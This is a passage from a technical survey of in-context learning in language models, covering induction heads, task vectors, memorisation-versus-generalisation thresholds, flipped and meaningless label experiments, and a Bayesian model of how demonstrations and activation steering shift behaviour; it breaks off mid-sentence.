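G2 uses an induction head, a pair of attention steps that researchers first identified in large language models. If the context is 4 7 1 4 7 3 4 2 6 4, the current state is 4. In the first layer, attention copies each state into the residual stream of the next position, so both 7s and the 2 carry a record that a 4 came before them. In the second layer, attention from the final 4 averages the states at the positions with that record. These are 7, 7 and 2, so the prediction gives 7 a weight of two thirds and 2 a weight of one third. The procedure works on new chains because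 it doesn't depend on any particular chain. It needs two layers, and one-layer networks reached neither G2 nor M2.

In M2 the second layer doesn't search for matches. The first layer turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector $\lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i)$, and attention in the second layer averages these vectors over the whole context. The final feedforward block, the part of the layer that handles each position separately, then combines the average with the current state $s_n$ to produce the prediction $\hat{\pi}_n$:

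$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i), \qquad \hat{\pi}_n = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n)$$

The function $\psi$ stands for this last step. The encoding $\lambda$ has to be nonlinear, because if it just added a vector for the first state to a vector for the second, the average would show how often each state occurred but not which states followed which.

Gibson and colleagues call $\varphi_n$ a task vector. When they took it from one chain's sequence and inserted it into a run on another chain's sequence, the network predicted according to the first chain's transition probabilities. During training, the information $\varphi_n$ carried about the chain's identity rose towards its maximum of $\log_2 K$ bits, or 6 bits for 64 chains. Simple decoders recovered the posterior over the training chains from $\varphi_n$ better than they recovered the transition frequencies. In this small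 network, at least, the posterior in the Bayesian account corresponds to something one can read out and replace.

The two methods need very different amounts of context. Gibson and colleagues calculated that, with 128 training chains, the ideal M2 predictor comes close to its best performance after about 100 tokens, while M1, which ignores the order of the states, needs about 1,000. G2 becomes comparable to M2 only at about 10,000 tokens. Singling out one of 128 equally likely chains takes 7 bits of information, which 100 tokens can easily provide. The general method has to estimate 10 sets of 9 free probabilities. After $t$ tokens, its excess loss is about half the number of free parameters divided by $t$, or $90/(2t)$ nats per token. This is 0.065 bits after 1,000 tokens and 0.0065 bits after 10,000.

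### Why the general method comes first, and why it gives way

For an ideal predictor, M2 has a lower loss than G2 on the training chains at any $K$. Gibson and colleagues attribute the detour through G2 to competition between two circuits. They treat the network's output as a weighted average of the circuits' predictions. Training shifts weight towards the circuit that currently gives the correct next state more probability, and a circuit with little weight receives only small corrections, so a small early lead can determine which circuit develops. An induction head takes about the same number of training steps to form whatever the number of chains, but memorising takes longer with more chains, and the two take equally long at about 94 chains.

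Two interventions support this explanation. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the induction head without altering the architecture, the first threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorising by feeding the network the identity of the chain, the threshold rose about tenfold. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on the network's random starting weights. Of 64 networks trained on 94 chains, some formed an induction head early and the others never did.

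The jump to G2 is abrupt because the induction head's two steps, copying the previous state and using those copies in a later layer, are of little use without each other. In a simplified network, Gibson and colleagues found two weak regularities in the data that push both steps in the right direction. In one, the next state is slightly more likely than chance, averaged over random chains, to repeat the state before the current one, so a little attention to the previous position helps immediately. The two steps strengthen slowly until they begin to reinforce each other, and then the loss drops sharply. Riechers and colleagues also reproduced a sudden drop in loss as induction heads formed on synthetic data.

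The second threshold seems to reflect limited capacity. In a reduced model of the memorising circuit, the number of chains at which memorising stopped helping grew roughly exponentially with the width of the task vector, until the vector held about 100 numbers, enough for a full transition table. Removing one hidden layer from the decoder $\psi$ cut this threshold tenfold, while adding a layer to the encoder barely changed it. With a wide enough task vector and enough chains, the same circuit also learned to generalise, by storing transition frequencies in the vector. So a network can have a task vector without having memorised its tasks.

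Wurgaft and colleagues describe the change from one method to the other without reference to circuits. They trained transformers on urns, linear regression and a classification task, and modelled the output as a mixture of $M$ and $G$. The log odds in favour of $M$ after $N$ training steps are

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \ln 2\,\left(C_M^{\beta} - C_G^{\beta}\right)$$

where $\Delta L$ is the amount by which $M$ has the lower loss on the training tasks, and $C_M$ and $C_G$ are the complexities of the two predictors. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated these complexities by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. $M$ has to include every training task, so $C_M$ grows with $K$. Early in training the second term dominates, and the network follows the simpler $G$. The first term grows with $N$, and the network eventually changes to $M$. With more tasks, $M$ becomes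 more complex and its advantage in loss shrinks, so the time until the change grows faster than in proportion to $K$, possibly without limit.

After fitting only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to each setting, Wurgaft and colleagues closely predicted the networks' outputs at stages and task counts not used in the fit. In linear regression the formula accounted for an average of 97% of the variance. It also fits the finding that networks with wider feedforward blocks memorise more, if one assumes a smaller complexity penalty for them. But it has no term for the speed at which a particular circuit learns. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the induction head's learning, the first threshold moved, although the loss and complexity of both ideal predictors stayed the same. Wurgaft and colleagues also consider their link between compressed size and complexity for a transformer crude.

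Cagnetta and Christensen derive the order of events for their topic model from the data alone, with no fitted parameters. The generalising rule turns $V$ counts into $V$ probabilities, and a network that learns this as a linear map has about $V^2$ numbers to estimate. From $D$ training tokens, it does so with an error of about $V^2/(2D)$ nats. The rule becomes worth using when this error is smaller than $G_V$, the loss that the rule saves compared with giving every token the same probability. The memorising predictor has $K(V-1)$ numbers to estimate, so its error is about $K(V-1)/(2D)$. The two methods therefore become available at

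$$D_{\text{general}} \approx \frac{V^2}{2G_V}, \qquad D_{\text{memorise}} \approx KV$$

The first quantity does not depend on the number of topics $K$, and the second is proportional to it. The general method appears first if $K$ is much larger than $V/(2G_V)$. In this model the saving $G_V$ cannot exceed about 0.42 nats, so this requires considerably more topics than possible tokens.

One-block transformers followed both scales. With 64 possible tokens and 32 topics, a transformer matched the memorising predictor on the training topics and did worse than a uniform guess on new ones. With 8,192 topics, it followed the generalising predictor on both. When Cagnetta and Christensen divided the number of training tokens by $KV$, the learning curves for different numbers of topics and possible tokens fell onto a single curve. The transformers lost the ability to learn new topics in context at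 about one training token per parameter of the topics. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that a growing training corpus will inevitably cause this loss unless limits on the network or its training prevent it. Gibson and colleagues' second threshold would be such a limit.

They also object to the word "memorising", because the network stores the topics rather than the training documents. It can still predict new documents on a known topic, as a base model does when it continues a recipe it has never seen.

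### Many tasks or varied tasks

The experiments so far measure task diversity by counting tasks, so a thousand nearly identical tasks would count as diverse. Goddard and colleagues distinguished the number of tasks from how much they differ. Their tasks were again linear functions, each with 10 weights that can be pictured as a point on a sphere in 10-dimensional space. They trained transformers only on tasks within a certain angle of a chosen point and tested them on tasks from the rest of the sphere.

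With training angles below about 120°, the networks did well on new tasks inside the training region and worse outside it. Above 120°, they did about equally well everywhere, including near the opposite pole. The ideal Bayesian predictor for the training region could not match this outside the region, because its estimate of the weights always stays inside. This threshold was nearly the same for networks of 2, 3 and 10 layers and for functions with fewer weights, but it rose to about 135° when the outputs were noisy.

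An angle of 120° covers about 94% of a 10-dimensional sphere, so the networks were extending a rule to the remaining 6%. In three dimensions, the same angle leaves out 25%. The new tasks also had the same linear form as the old ones, whereas Yadlowsky and colleagues tested functions of a new form, such as the sum of a line and a wave. This may explain much of the difference between the two results.

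Goddard and colleagues trained 480 models, each on between 4 and 2,048 tasks, with angles from 15° to 180°, to see how the two kinds of diversity interact. With too few tasks, the models fitted the training tasks and failed on all others. With many tasks from a small region, they could handle new tasks only from that region. They handled the whole sphere when the tasks were both numerous and widely spread. On tasks from its own region, though, a network with a narrow training range needed fewer examples than ordinary least squares, the standard method for estimating weights with no prior knowledge of them.

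Adding training tasks can even increase a model's error. Letey and colleagues derived an exact formula for the error of a simplified attention layer on linear regression. The error falls as the number of training tasks grows if the test tasks resemble the training tasks, but it can rise if the test tasks lie mainly in directions in which the training tasks vary little. Task frequencies also matter. Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, find that heavy-tailed distributions, in which unusual tasks are more common, make it easier to select the right task when the test distribution shifts but worsen generalisation, especially when data are scarce.

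### What carries over to web text

The numerical thresholds, such as 94 chains or 120°, apply only to the experiments that produced them. Yadlowsky and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as a task family in natural language. They also tried to train a model on their one-dimensional functions with the numbers converted to tokens, as a language model would receive them, but could not get the loss to fall significantly.

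The general pattern is more likely to hold, with models first learning simple rules that work across many tasks, then storing knowledge of particular tasks as they see more data on each. The artificial mixtures mostly give every task the same share of the training data, whereas the web contains some tasks millions of times and others hardly at all. In the topic model, the error on a stored topic depends on the number of training tokens from that topic. If something similar is true of language, a base model would change from one method to the other at different times for different tasks. It could recognise common tasks from a short prompt while still having to estimate a rare task's rule from the examples.

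Two studies have altered real pretraining text to see which parts matter. *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* tests four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.6 billion parameters. It defines a parallel structure as a pair of phrases in the same window of text that follow a common pattern, such as "mortality rates again in 2015" and "Infant mortality in 2013". To find such pairs, the researchers trained a model for one step on the earlier phrase and checked whether this improved its prediction of the later one. They then replaced the last token of the later phrase with a random one and continued training the models on the altered text.

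Replacing the expected endings of patterns with random tokens lowered accuracy on few-shot prompts by 51% relative to models that continued training on clean text. Corrupting the same number of randomly chosen tokens lowered it by 2%. The test tasks were simple, such as putting a verb into the past tense or copying a word. The drop remained when the researchers left out plain repetitions, so the models had been learning from more than copying. The two phrases sharing a pattern were 343 tokens apart on average, which may help explain why early demonstrations in a long prompt still have an effect. However, the models had already learned from ordinary text before the experiment, and the random tokens may have actively taught them to ignore patterns. The 51% therefore probably overstates the effect of leaving such text out of pretraining.

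Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, intervened during the pretraining of Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. Pythia is a family of base models with public training data. They estimated how strongly each training sample from the period when induction heads form pushed the weights of those heads towards induction. The most influential samples were full of repeated structure: XML tags, LaTeX, program code, database rows and even meaningless repeated strings.

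They then retrained the models with changes to at most 10% of the samples. Removing the most influential samples made induction heads form later or more weakly, and repeating them made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating random samples had hardly any effect. In-context learning improved or worsened along with the heads, which supports a causal link between the two, at least in models this small. But the heads eventually reached similar strength in all versions. Induction increased even when Chen and colleagues blocked learning from a random 95% of the samples. Repetitive text therefore affects how soon induction heads form, but the tendency to form them comes from the training text as a whole.

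## Do examples identify a known task or teach a new one?

Unlike the artificial mixtures, web text does not come with a list of tasks. To find out what a language model takes from its demonstrations, experimenters therefore change the demonstrations and see which changes matter. They usually change the labels (the answers in a classification task, such as "positive" and "negative").

Reynolds and McDonell (2021) started the dispute in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* by objecting to the title of the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. In their view, GPT-3 often learns nothing from its demonstrations, which mainly locate a task among those it can already do. Their test case was translation from French to English. Ten translated sentences can't teach anyone French vocabulary and grammar, so GPT-3 must have learned these in pretraining.

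If demonstrations only locate the task, a good prompt should do the same without them. Reynolds and McDonell compared two prompt layouts for translation using BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. In OpenAI's layout, a mid-sized GPT-3 model scored 18.7 with no demonstrations and 27.9 with ten. In a layout with just the names of the two languages, each followed by a colon, it scored 33.3 with none and 33.4 with ten. One demonstration in this second layout lowered the score to 27.6, because the model treated the demonstration as part of a continuing story.

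OpenAI had reported a higher score, 38.3, with 64 demonstrations, but Reynolds and McDonell could not repeat that test. Translation also favors their view, because nobody expects a few sentences to teach a language. A better test would use a task that a few examples could teach.

### What altered labels can show

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, define the two possibilities. In task recognition, the model uses the inputs and the labels in the prompt, but not the information about which label belongs to which input:

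$$p_\theta(y \mid x, \{(x_i, y_i)\}) = p_\theta(y \mid x, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

Here $x$ is the new input, $y$ is its label, and each $(x_i, y_i)$ is a demonstration. A list of film reviews, each labeled "positive" or "negative", suggests sentiment classification no matter which label each review has. In task learning, the model uses the demonstrations to learn a new mapping from inputs to labels.

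Suppose the task is to sort film reviews. A model that could only recognise tasks would answer differently from one that relied only on the pairs:

| Labels in the demonstrations | Recognition only | Pairs only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Random | Correct | Chance |
| Flipped ("negative" for every good review, and vice versa) | Correct | Reversed |
| Meaningless ("foo" and "bar") | Chance | Correct, with the new labels |

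Correct labels can't separate the two, yet ordinary few-shot benchmarks use nothing else.

### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested six models, from GPT-2 Large to GPT-3, on 26 datasets, with 16 demonstrations in each prompt. Five were base models, and the sixth had extra training on few-shot prompts. Replacing the correct labels with random ones usually lowered scores by no more than 5 points. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification tasks and 1.7 in multiple-choice tasks. In the worst case, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter base model, lost nearly 14 points on sentences from financial news.

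Random labels contain no information about how to sort the inputs, so any accuracy above chance must come from pretraining. This is why a small drop in accuracy supports recognition. Other parts of the demonstrations mattered more. When Min and colleagues replaced the inputs with sentences from an unrelated source, most models' scores fell by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the models had to predict the label from the input. Demonstrations that did not pair each input with a label were about as useful as no demonstrations.

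These results show that the models didn't need to learn from the pairs, because they already associated good reviews with the word "positive". The models may still have been able to learn from them.

An ideal Bayesian predictor would also detect that the labels were random. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of the labels in real lists of reviews are correct. If a prompt has eight correct labels and eight wrong ones, the evidence favours a source that labels reviews by tossing a coin over ordinary sentiment classification by about 19 bits. The predictor could still be accurate, because accuracy depends only on which label is more probable, and a little remaining weight on ordinary classification is enough to make the correct label more probable. The experiment would then not detect a large fall in confidence.

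### Flipped and meaningless labels

*Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, by Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), tests models on six two-class classification tasks, using 16 demonstrations per class with flipped labels. The researchers scored answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the flipped demonstrations would fall below 50%. The post-trained model text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, compared with 9.7% for a perfect reversal. Among base models, Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, but even the largest GPT-3 fell only to about chance.

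The flipped prompt contains the same reviews and the same two labels as the ordinary one, and only the pairing differs. A model that could only recognize a known task would ignore the pairing and answer both prompts the same way. PaLM answered them differently, so it did more than recognize a known task.

The smaller models did not reverse their answers even after 32 flipped demonstrations. With the 95% figure from above, each demonstration adds 4.2 bits of evidence for reversed labels over ordinary ones, so five would be enough even if the ordinary task were a million times more common in the training text. The smaller models therefore either gave reversed labels almost no prior probability or made poor use of the demonstrations. Poor use is at least part of the explanation, because smaller models also lost more accuracy than larger ones when Wei and colleagues used "foo" and "bar" as labels,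 which don't contradict anything learned in pretraining.

Pan and colleagues compared correct, random and meaningless labels on 16 datasets, using base models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families. In the meaningless condition, they removed all task descriptions and used digits, letters or symbols as labels. They reassigned these labels for each prompt because they found that models tended to associate even "0" with "negative".

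With random labels, the smallest GPT-3, at 350 million parameters, scored about 10 points above chance after eight demonstrations. Larger models and more demonstrations improved this little. With meaningless labels, small models did poorly however many demonstrations they had, but large models kept improving as they got more. After 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did about as well as with correct labels. The same GPT-3 had failed to reverse its answers in Wei and colleagues' tests, so learning new labels for a familiar distinction is evidently easier than reversing the old ones.

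However, a model may need to learn very little to succeed with meaningless labels. If it recognises that a prompt is about sentiment, it only has to find out whether "0" means positive or negative, which is 1 bit of information. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that models might be mapping the demonstrations back to concepts from pretraining, which they call an advanced form of task recognition.

Mao and colleagues therefore prefer a stricter definition, under which a model learns only if it can fit a function outside the class it acquired in pretraining. This definition works for networks trained on regression, but nobody knows exactly which functions a model acquires from web text. Wei and colleagues came closest to testing it with rows of 16 random numbers, labeled by whether a hidden weighted sum of the numbers exceeded a threshold. The largest of OpenAI's Codex models, which are built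 for code, beat random guessing by 19 points, while the smaller ones beat it by at most 9.

In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) reported that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that models in which they compete more strongly are worse at in-context learning. All these results concern models from before 2025.

### Learning when the inputs are in cipher

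Changing the labels leaves the inputs readable, so a model can still recognise much of the task. In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) changed the inputs instead. In one version, they replaced many of the words using a fixed code, so that every "love" might become "today". In the other, they replaced the same words with a randomly chosen word each time. Both versions leave the same words unchanged to help the model recognise the task, but only the first has a code the model can learn, so the difference in accuracy measures learning.

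The tests used four base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each given 20 demonstrations. On two sets of reviews, the fixed code gave an advantage of 3.0 to 7.6 points. On tasks that involve completing a passage or working out what a pronoun refers to, the advantage ranged from slightly below zero to 9.5 points. For Llama-3.1-8B on Amazon reviews, the advantage grew from 4.7 points with five demonstrations to 10.1 with fifty.

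So these base models learn a little from the prompt. A model could gain this advantage without breaking the code, for instance by associating "today" with favourable reviews because it often appears in them. That would still be learning by Pan and colleagues' definition, because the association exists only in the prompt.

### How much examples add to familiar tasks

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) repeated the comparison of correct and flipped labels on recent models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, most of them post-trained. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a post-trained Llama-3.1-8B. In tasks with more than two labels, "flipped" means that each label consistently took the place of another.

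| Task | No demonstrations | 8 correct | 8 flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (SST-2) | 90.4 | 92.5 | 47.4 |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 92.4 | 93.7 | 48.4 |
| Topics of news stories (AG News) | 76.0 | 85.6 | 43.9 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 60.2 | 74.8 | 53.9 |
| Whether two questions are duplicates (QQP) | 40.6 | 78.4 | 71.6 |

Correct demonstrations added only 1 to 2 points on film reviews, where the instruction alone gave over 90% accuracy. On detecting duplicate questions, correct demonstrations added 38 points, but demonstrations with flipped labels added 31, so most of the improvement can't have come from learning which label goes with which input. With the instruction alone, the model scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so it probably had trouble that any demonstrations would fix, either with the question it was asked or with the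 answer format.

Krishna Kumar concludes that prompts can't override the meaning of labels in models of this size, but the accuracies support only a weaker conclusion. Kumar cites a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, but the rate would be zero for any model, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped one. After eight flipped demonstrations, the model gave the flipped label for a little over half of the reviews, so the demonstrations had disrupted the old mapping without fully replacing it. Wei and colleagues had used four times as many demonstrations on their two-way tasks.

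Other recent results also suggest that flipped labels are difficult but not impossible for smaller models. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) found that LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with flipped labels than with ordinary ones, both in accuracy and in the probabilities they assigned. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports progress on flipped tasks such as hate-speech detection even for models with little over a billion parameters, including some without attention. These models may not have fully reversed the labels, because a model that keeps to the usual labels scores near zero on a flipped task and can improve just by becoming unsure which label to give. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025)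 reports that models need substantially more demonstrations to flip sentiment labels than to adopt a persona.

Fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, works better than prompting alone. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), models had to judge whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, but with "yes" and "no" swapped. Prompting alone did very badly, and fine-tuning did much better.

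For tasks with ordinary labels, a few demonstrations are often enough. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, tested how well five post-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters judge whether one sentence follows from another. A few demonstrations that covered each label worked as well as longer prompts or better, though the effect varied by model and dataset. With a single demonstration, most models' scores depended noticeably on which label it had.

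### When the examples leave out the right answer

Even on a familiar task, demonstrations in the right format aren't always enough, which suggests that models do more than recognize the task. In *In-Context Fixation*, Ming Liu (2026) had six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters label descriptions such as "barks, fetches sticks" as dog or cat. When all eight demonstrations had the label "cat", accuracy on descriptions of dogs was between 0 and 12%, compared with 51 to 86% with a balanced mix of labels. Random labels reduced accuracy much less. In a version with four animals, where guessing would give 25%, models with random labels still answered 45 to 73% correctly.

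This fits Min and colleagues' finding that the set of labels matters more than how they are paired with inputs. Recognition, as Pan and colleagues define it, can use that set, which here contains only "cat". When the labels were nonsense words drawn from "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb", four models gave 42 to 67% of the probability to those five words and less than 0.2% to "dog".

Liu considers this inconsistent with the Bayesian account, because varied nonsense matches no known concept and should leave the model free to answer "dog". That objection works only if every source in the mixture is a meaningful classification task. Web text also contains lists whose last column holds unfamiliar codes, so after eight lines ending in nonsense words, the best guess is that the ninth will end in one too.

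The effect of order is harder to explain with a Bayesian predictor that treats the demonstrations as interchangeable. One correct "dog" demonstration in the last position raised accuracy from 0 to 100%, while the same demonstration in the first position had no effect. Liu also found that the middle layers of Llama-3.2-1B still favoured the correct animal after the misleading prompt and that later layers overrode this, so the prompt had blocked the use of knowledge the model still had.

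### A circuit that works before the examples arrive

Even success on a new mapping doesn't prove that the demonstrations built a new procedure. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel (2026) looked inside three small models, Gemma 2-2B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B, as they completed patterns of arbitrary words. Each demonstration has three words. Under the rule ABA, the third word repeats the first, as in "lamp, river, lamp", and under ABB it repeats the second. The words change from one demonstration to the next, so remembered associations between them don't help.

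Earlier work had identified three groups of attention heads that process such patterns one after another. Abstraction heads convert the words of each demonstration into roles, A or B. Induction heads then predict the next role, and retrieval heads fetch the word that has that role in the current line. Wessel asked whether more demonstrations bring in new heads or strengthen the same ones.

Gemma's accuracy on ABA was 17% after one demonstration, 93% after four and 99% after ten. To measure each attention head's contribution, Wessel copied its output from a prompt with one rule into a prompt with the other and recorded how far the answer shifted. In Gemma, largely the same heads had the biggest effects at every stage, and the effect of the strongest induction head on ABB grew about eightfold between one demonstration and ten. In Qwen, the top heads changed rank more often, but few new heads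 entered the group.

Wessel then transplanted the outputs of these heads from a run with ten demonstrations into runs with fewer. With one demonstration, this raised Gemma's accuracy on ABA from 17% to 88%. With no demonstrations, the prompt is just two words, with no indication of the rule. Transplanting the outputs of 7 induction heads and 9 retrieval heads into this run raised accuracy from 1% to 56% on ABA and from 8% to 73% on ABB. The model could give either answer to the same two words, depending on which rule the ten demonstrations had followed. Transplanting the outputs of random heads had no such effect, and retrieval heads alone reached only 18% on ABA, so the transplant supplied more than a finished answer.

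In another test, Wessel built a function vector by summing the average outputs of 29 attention heads, then added it to the residual stream of prompts with no demonstrations. At 25 times its natural strength, the vector raised accuracy on ABA to 86%. Accuracy fell to 13% when Wessel also disabled the retrieval heads, so the model still needed those heads to apply the rule that the vector supplied.

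This outcome was in one sense inevitable, because the weights are fixed and whatever carries out the task must already be in them. It is more informative that the same heads carry out the task with one demonstration and with ten, since the model could have switched to others. The result also doesn't show that the demonstrations teach nothing, because the transplanted activations came from a run with ten demonstrations and contained the choice between ABA and ABB, which the two-word prompt lacks.

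However, the tasks are simple and depend largely on copying. Wessel found similar growth in Gemma on puzzles that change a letter in a short string, but did not repeat the transplants there. The method also finds only heads that distinguish one rule from the other, so it would miss any that serve both.

### Why the answer varies with the task and the model

Wessel's circuit applies a known procedure to a new case, as the induction heads in the previous section did with unseen Markov chains. The model already had the procedure, but the particular mapping from inputs to outputs was new. The two sides of the dispute disagree partly because one describes the task as the procedure and the other describes it as the mapping.

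It is more useful to ask how much information the demonstrations must still supply after the model has recognised what it can. For film reviews with the usual labels, they must supply almost none. If the labels are meaningless, matching two of them to their classes takes 1 bit, and matching four takes $\log_2 4! \approx 4.6$ bits. In a cipher where each replaced word could stand for any of 4,096 others, decoding each one takes 12 bits. For the hidden weighted sum of 16 numbers, specifying each weight to only 3 bits would take 48 bits, but 32 demonstrations with two possible labels can supply at most 32 bits. Even an ideal learner would therefore make mistakes, which makes the modest score of the largest Codex model less surprising.

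Reynolds and McDonell's view that examples identify a known task still fits most ordinary few-shot prompts, where the task is familiar and the examples mainly settle the format and the set of answers. But they were wrong if they meant that models can't use the input-output pairs in the examples. Experiments with meaningless labels, flipped labels and ciphers show that models can, though the two label experiments show this most clearly in large models.

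Model size seems to matter independently of training data. The three PaLM models had the same training data, but when judging whether one sentence follows from another, with "foo" and "bar" as labels, the 8- and 62-billion-parameter models were near chance and the 540-billion-parameter model was well above it. Wei and colleagues leave the reason open. Text that defines its own codes, such as a table with a key, may be so rare that only large models learn to use it fully. In the cipher experiments, though, Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate overall than the 8B model but gained no more from the fixed code.

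Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM post-trained to follow instructions, learned meaningless labels better than the base model, by 9.6 points at the smallest size. But its accuracy never fell below chance when the labels were flipped. Flipped-label tests on post-trained models may therefore underestimate how far a prompt can move a base model away from what it learned in pretraining.

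## How many examples does a switch take?

Flipped labels are a good test of how quickly a prompt can change a model's behaviour, because the model starts with a strong preference for the usual labels. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues used flipped labels in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, and also tested whether a model takes on a character trait, such as an interest in music. A trait prompt lists statements, each followed by the "yes" or "no" that someone with the trait would give, and ends with a new statement. Post-training discourages most of the traits they tested.

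The prompts contained up to 128 demonstrations. When the model started out unlikely to give the demonstrated kind of answer, the probability of that answer barely moved at first, then rose quickly and levelled off. The earlier ten-bit example, where evidence accumulated at a steady rate, produced a similar curve. In these models, however, each demonstration seems to add less evidence than the one before.

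### Evidence with diminishing returns

Let $c$ be the target behaviour, such as using the flipped labels, let $c'$ be everything else, and let $x$ be a prompt with $N$ demonstrations. As in the ten-bit example, the log odds in favour of $c$ are the prior log odds plus the evidence from the prompt. Bigelow and colleagues first assume that every label that contradicts a behaviour lowers that behaviour's log probability by the same amount. The evidence is then proportional to $N$ if all the labels fit $c$.

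Earlier measurements had shown that evidence grows more slowly than the number of demonstrations. The loss on the $n$-th demonstration exceeds its floor by roughly $A/n^{\alpha}$, and summing this excess from 1 to $N$ gives about $\frac{A}{1-\alpha}N^{1-\alpha}$. Bigelow and colleagues therefore replace the evidence term with $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$, where $\gamma$ is a constant. If $\alpha$ is 1/2, four times as many demonstrations supply only twice as much evidence. Converting the log odds back into a probability gives an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid).

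This slowdown has been measured, but it does not follow from Bayes' rule. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) analyses an ideal learner for which every demonstration favours the right task over every rival. The learner's log odds for the right task eventually grow linearly, at a rate set by the rival hardest to distinguish from it. Growth may slow early on, as the easy rivals drop out, but it would not keep slowing.

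### Steering as a change of prior

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its residual stream. To find the vector, Bigelow and colleagues ran each model on two contrasting sets of prompts and subtracted one set's average activation at the last token from the other's. They added $m$ times this difference at a single layer, layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B.

They assume that the model represents a behaviour as a direction in its activations, so that the log odds depend linearly on how far the activations lie along it. Moving them by $m$ steps then changes the log odds by a fixed amount, $am$, whatever the prompt contains. A different prior would have the same effect, so they treat steering as a change of prior. With $b$ for the original prior log odds, the whole model is

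$$\log\frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = b + am + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

The two behaviours are equally likely when the right side is zero, which happens at

$$N^* = \left(-\frac{b + am}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

The table shows what this implies for an invented task. As in the earlier example, the prior log odds are −10 bits and the first demonstration adds 2.5 bits, but $\alpha$ is now 1/2. Steering adds or subtracts 2.5 bits.

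| Demonstrations | Steered away | No steering | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 3% | 15% |
| 9 | 3% | 15% | 50% |
| 16 | 15% | 50% | 85% |
| 25 | 50% | 85% | 97% |
| 36 | 85% | 97% | 99.5% |

Without steering, the switch takes 16 demonstrations, compared with four when the evidence is steady. Steering as strong as one initial demonstration moves the crossover to 9 if it favors the task, or to 25 if it opposes it. Steering makes a large difference near the crossover and very little on the plateaus. With this value of $\alpha$, a task with twice the prior log odds against it needs four times as many demonstrations.

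The switch is also more gradual than it may look on a graph. The probability climbs from 15% to 85% between the ninth demonstration and the twenty-fifth, which looks steep when the number of demonstrations is plotted on a logarithmic scale.

### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each model and dataset, they varied the number of demonstrations (25 values) and the steering strength (29 values), and averaged the probabilities over 100 random prompts at each setting. They fitted the four constants $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ to these averages, then predicted the results at steering strengths they had left out of the fit.

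For Llama, the correlation between predicted and measured probabilities averaged 0.98 across the five main trait datasets, and it was about as high for the other two models. The correlation was 0.96 for flipped sentiment labels and 0.87 for traits the model already tended to show, such as an interest in music. The formula also fitted a post-trained Llama-3.1-70B, which switched after only a few demonstrations.

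Most impressively, the formula adds the effects of steering and demonstrations with no interaction term, yet it predicted the whole curve at a new steering strength from the same four constants. It also predicted where the crossover would fall, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 across the three smaller models.

The test was easier in other ways too. The fit always included every number of demonstrations, so the test never involved predicting results for long prompts from results for short ones. Bigelow and colleagues had chosen datasets on which they expected the models to get close to 100% within 128 demonstrations. Many of the averages lie on the upper plateau, where almost any rising curve would fit. Averaging may also hide what happens in individual prompts. If each prompt switched abruptly at a different point, the average would still be a smooth curve.

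Steering acts like a change of prior only within limits. Very strong steering pushed the probabilities towards 50% even after many demonstrations, and in one other model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. How long the steering lasts also matters. Bigelow and colleagues kept the vector in place while the model read the prompt. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, instead added a vector once, at the end of a list of coin flips, and then showed the model 16 new flips. Post-trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B kept at most 12% and 24% of the vector's effect, respectively, but over 40% of the effect of real flips. A neutral passage of the same length didn't remove the vector's effect, so the new flips must have removed it. The newer Qwen3.8-27B kept the vector's effect about as well as the effect of real flips.

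### Other curves fit too

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, stay closer to Bayes' rule. They assume that all demonstrations are equally informative, so the log odds grow in a straight line. If $\sigma$ is the function that turns log odds into a probability, one can write their law for the probability of the next example as

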